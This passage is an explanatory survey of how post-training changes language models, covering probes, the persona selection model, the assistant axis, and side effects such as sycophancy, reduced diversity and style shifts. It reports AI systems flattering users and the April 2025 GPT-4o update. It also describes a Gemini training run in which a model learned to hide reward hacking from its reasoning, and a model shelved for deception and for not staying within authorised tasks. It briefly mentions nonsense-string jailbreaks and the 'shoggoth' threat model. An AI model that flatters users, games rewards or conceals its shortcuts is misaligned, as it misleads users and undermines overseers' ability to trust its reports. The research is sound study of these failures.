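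Fine-tuning on a small dataset with correct labels raised d′ on new articles to 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. Probes on the text worked about as well as before, so the training had taught the model to use information it already had. But the same training pushed answers on short chat messages below chance (d′ = −0.58), because some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. The experiment did not reproduce the decline caused by OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, so the cause of that decline is still unknown.

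### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence side by side. Other measurements suggest that post-training affects them differently.

Knowledge seems to change least. Laubrock's probes scored slightly higher on simple statements about varied facts after post-training in three models, and slightly lower in the other three. This agrees with GPT-4's average exam score, which barely changed.

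Truthfulness depends more on how the model uses its knowledge. Laubrock trained a probe on affirmative geographical statements and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked most of the negated statements the wrong way round, as if the word "not" were missing. After supervised fine-tuning, it mostly ranked them correctly.

Researchers have found only a few features specific to tuned models. Some of these involve refusal, as one would expect of behaviour that developers train deliberately.

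Confidence becomes more extreme after fine-tuning. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, a difference that should shift an ideal judge's log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six tuned models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The tuned models also gave more extreme odds in general, which resembles the loss of calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

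### The persona selection model

One explanation for this reuse is Anthropic's persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in February 2026. In this theory, the network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, including the Assistant, and post-training refines the Assistant's traits, which largely determine how the chat model behaves. The three researchers credit earlier writers with the basic idea and support it with three kinds of evidence.

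According to the theory, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code may also express a wish to harm people, and why it doesn't do so if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

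Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. Post-training probably didn't reward such claims, but they are common in text written by people.

Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that controls much of the harmful behaviour caused by narrow training on bad examples. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. This result is valuable because it comes from a large commercial model.

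Anthropic also lists behaviour that seems unlike that of any human character. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and a single reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 both denied and confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8. Strings of near-nonsense can make some models comply with harmful requests. Anthropic explains these as failed attempts by the network to simulate the Assistant, much as an author may give a character a wrong fact by mistake. That is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could count as a failed simulation.

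### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They had three tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers then averaged the model's internal states over only the responses in which it had adopted the role, which gave them a vector for each role.

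In all three models, the characters differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as analysts and reviewers. The models' default character, the Assistant, was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average state of the default Assistant minus the average state of the role-playing characters.

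When Qwen was pushed along this axis away from the Assistant, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and invented a human name and career. Limiting how far the models' internal state could drift in that direction cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

The researchers then steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axis found in their tuned versions. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. When steered towards the Assistant, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. So the direction already had a related meaning before post-training, and post-training apparently added other associations,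 such as being an AI.

Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that the axes of base and tuned models looked very similar, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. For the comparison of character vectors, the Gemma base model processed responses written by the tuned model, so it only had to represent differences between characters in existing text, not produce the characters itself. The steering test avoids this problem, but its axis also came from the tuned model, so it could not show whether a base model organises its own characters in the same way.

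### How complete is the theory?

The persona selection model could describe much of an assistant's behaviour and still miss something important. Anthropic sets out a range of alternatives. At one extreme, the network is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a friendly mask, with goals of its own that it plays the Assistant to serve. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A router trained to keep users engaged could do so even if none of the characters had that aim.

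*are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post on LessWrong, argues that giving the Assistant good values may be most of what safety requires if the operating-system view is right, but is not enough if the shoggoth view is right. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a separate objection, that a persona would not develop into a superintelligence as a human would, and so would not end up with the values that humans would reach. That could be true even if the theory describes today's assistants well.

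Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show them outside conversations too, so this is evidence against the extreme view of the network as a shoggoth.

A coin-flip experiment provides evidence against the view that the model is purely a simulator of characters. Anthropic wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if it landed tails, then had the model continue the user's text. In one example, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected predictions outside the Assistant's turns, which should not happen in a pure simulator.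 Anthropic suggests that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but a shoggoth that shared the Assistant's preferences would produce the same result.

According to *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), the theory implies that researchers can understand much of a tuned model's behaviour by examining its base model, or all of it in the theory's strongest version. Consistent goals that persist across different characters, or that appear outside conversations and have no counterpart in the base model, would be serious evidence against the theory. A growing share of features found only in tuned models would be too, particularly if those features controlled planning and not just refusals or chat formatting.

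Reinforcement learning makes such tests more important because it can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. Programs that learn chess or Go from scratch become skilled at pursuing a goal without any human characters to imitate. A reader of Anthropic's post on LessWrong asked what would happen once reinforcement learning used more computing power than pre-training. Anthropic expects larger post-training runs to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Its informal impression was that the theory had not become a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Repeating the coin-flip test and the feature comparisons on each new model and its base version would show whether the differences between them are growing.

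## Side effects observed in tuned and deployed models

Fine-tuning can also give a model unintended habits, such as flattering its users or giving everyone much the same answer. Better judgements may remove a habit that comes from the judgements used in training, but a habit that comes from the training method may persist even with perfect data.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4 and Claude 2

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 1.3, GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2 in four ways:

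- *Feedback.* The researchers asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that they liked or disliked the text. The comments became more positive or more negative to match.
- *Doubt.* After the model answered a question, the researchers said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India.
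- *Suggested answers.* When the user tentatively proposed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 lost the most and GPT-4 the least.
- *Repeated mistakes.* The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The models often repeated the wrong name without correcting it.

The poem test used only poems that each model could attribute correctly when asked, so the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. But all five models had been fine-tuned with human feedback, and without base models for comparison, the tests cannot show that the feedback caused this behavior.

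### What raters reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

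Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, but the effect was small, since no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the error. The reward model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became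 less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Using the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from an earlier Claude model instead reduced both the repetition of users' mistakes and deference to their suggested answers. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pre-training or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

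One simple remedy worked fairly well. The researchers started each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. The model evidently had some ability to distinguish truth from flattery, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect this.

#### When agreement is right

A count of answers that agree with the user includes justified agreement as well as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They had a model grade how strongly each answer supported the user's claim, on a seven-step scale, and judge whether the claim deserved support. They applied this method to three public sets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's.

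| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong, the result depended on the dataset. On mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. But annotators recruited in five countries for Community Alignment, a dataset created to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. *ELEPHANT* (2025) also found a partial bias in 1,404 requests for personal advice, where preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

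These results weaken the claim that people simply teach models to flatter. The data could still be a cause, because reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty magnifies slight preferences. A model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may also learn to agree in general.

#### AI judges and newer models

A model that replaces human judges may still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as empathy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

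The researchers then trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using rubrics that promoted each of 20 qualities or its opposite. After 1,000 updates, the copies trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten updates to 3 points. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce the effect, and with 20 random qualities, the gaps went in both directions.

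They also tested 14 finished models from 2024 to 2026 on messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All of these models had been through post-training, so post-training does not inevitably produce high rates of sycophancy. But placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

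### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In the reinforcement learning for such updates, OpenAI combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes reward answers for agreeing with them.

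OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, and the signal from users scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the signals are weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points. If the same scores are weighted equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

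The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its accounts contain no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the role of that data is plausible but unproven.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before launch:

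- *Standard test sets* covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy.
- *Safety tests* concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help.
- *A trial with a small number of users* suggested that they liked the new version.
- *Expert testers* talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

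OpenAI launched the update because users in a trial responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. Like the new reward, the trial relied on people's immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

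OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials looked good, and would give testers' impressions more weight. These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a shift towards sycophancy, but the cause is how the rewards are chosen and weighted.

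### Less varied answers

A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give nearly the same one each time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured this loss of variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They compared models trained to summarise texts and follow instructions after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. The RLHF models did better on requests unlike those in training, but their answers to any one request were much less varied. By some measures, their answers to different requests were also more alike.

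The ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not require this. If two answers earn the same reward, training should leave their relative probabilities as they were. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that equally good answers do not earn the same reward, because people like text that feels familiar. It models a rater's score as the answer's true quality plus α × log p₀, where p₀ is the answer's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the liking for typical text. Putting this score into the formula for the ideal tuned model gives:

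p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Whenever α is above zero, the exponent is greater than one, and probability shifts toward the most typical answers. If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was ten times as probable as an equally good alternative becomes a hundred times as probable.

To test the idea, the researchers compared answers that human raters had judged equally correct for the same request. The raters still tended to give higher overall marks to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. This supports the assumption about raters, although familiar wording may also be clearer and so deserve a higher mark.

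The proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes, each with its probability, instead of one. The most typical reply is then a varied list, so the model's preference for typical text no longer works against variety. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. The tuned models had thus kept much of their base models' variety but did not produce it by default.

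The raters' taste is a fault in the data, but the training method also contributes. A low β enlarges the exponent, and without the KL penalty, nothing in the objective rewards the model for keeping more than one good answer.

### A shift in style

Tuned models are also worse at writing like other people. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English and had them continue. They then used six scales, which linguists derive from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, to compare the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. One scale runs from personal, conversational prose to dense, informational prose.

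Most models wrote more informational prose than the original and spelled out references that a human writer would leave to the context. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, differing from them on average about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts. GPT-4.5 strung adjectives together when it continued a memoir about the author's changing idea of hope, writing of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

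A comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5 found that much of the change between them was in fiction. News and academic texts hardly changed, perhaps because their usual style is already close to an assistant's. However, both versions had been through RLHF, so neither was a true base model.

Some of the shift comes from the prompt. The base models continued the text without an instruction, while the tuned models needed one. When Milička and colleagues replaced their short instruction with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023, the style of GPT-3.5 changed so much that it was closer to the style of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction. Changing the randomness of sampling had no systematic effect. The study does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but the instructions and example answers that define an assistant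 seem a more likely cause of the shift than any property of the training algorithms.

### Worse predictions of human behaviour

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to try out a survey or an experiment. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuned models are suited to this use. They collected transcripts of psychological experiments in which 208,021 participants gave almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't, and one participant pressed R for "seaplane". A good model of human behaviour has to allow for such errors, though a good assistant should avoid them.

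The model reads a transcript up to the participant's response, and the researchers record the probability p that the model gives to that response. The score is the average of −ln p, the same loss that pre-training uses, so lower is better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%.

The researchers compared each tuned model with its base model using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the values. Tuned models predicted people less accurately in almost every comparison. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, so the finding's consistency is more notable than its size.

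The gap has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that each new tuned model predicts people worse than the last.

#### More than overconfidence

Tuned models tend to give more extreme probabilities, as GPT-4's poorer calibration after tuning showed, and this alone could worsen the score. Suppose people choose E in 70% of cases. A model that gives E a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93, even though both assign E the highest probability and are right 70% of the time.

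Binz and colleagues also measured how often each model's most likely response was the one the person chose. Tuned models did worse than their base models on this test. Overconfidence alone should not have lowered their scores, so fine-tuning must also have changed which responses they rank as most likely.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from human text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference, with d between −0.02 and 0.02.

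Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on tasks absent from its training, with an average d of 0.28. Fine-tuning can therefore improve or worsen these predictions, and the decline comes from what developers train assistants to do.

### Hidden shortcuts and a shelved model

A penalty can teach a model to hide a fault. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning the reward without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

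Over the course of the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the acknowledged ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

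In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the other model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and not part of any production model. Reinforcement learning reduces whatever the penalty can detect, and mentioning a shortcut is easier to detect than taking one, so this method leads to concealment. Withholding the reasoning from the grader, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment, avoids that pressure, but stopping the shortcuts requires better checks on the solutions.

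In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks. Without results from each stage of training, outsiders cannot tell whether the data, the rewards or the method was at fault. Unlike in its April 2025 decision about GPT-4o, OpenAI treated poor results on behaviour as enough to stop a release.
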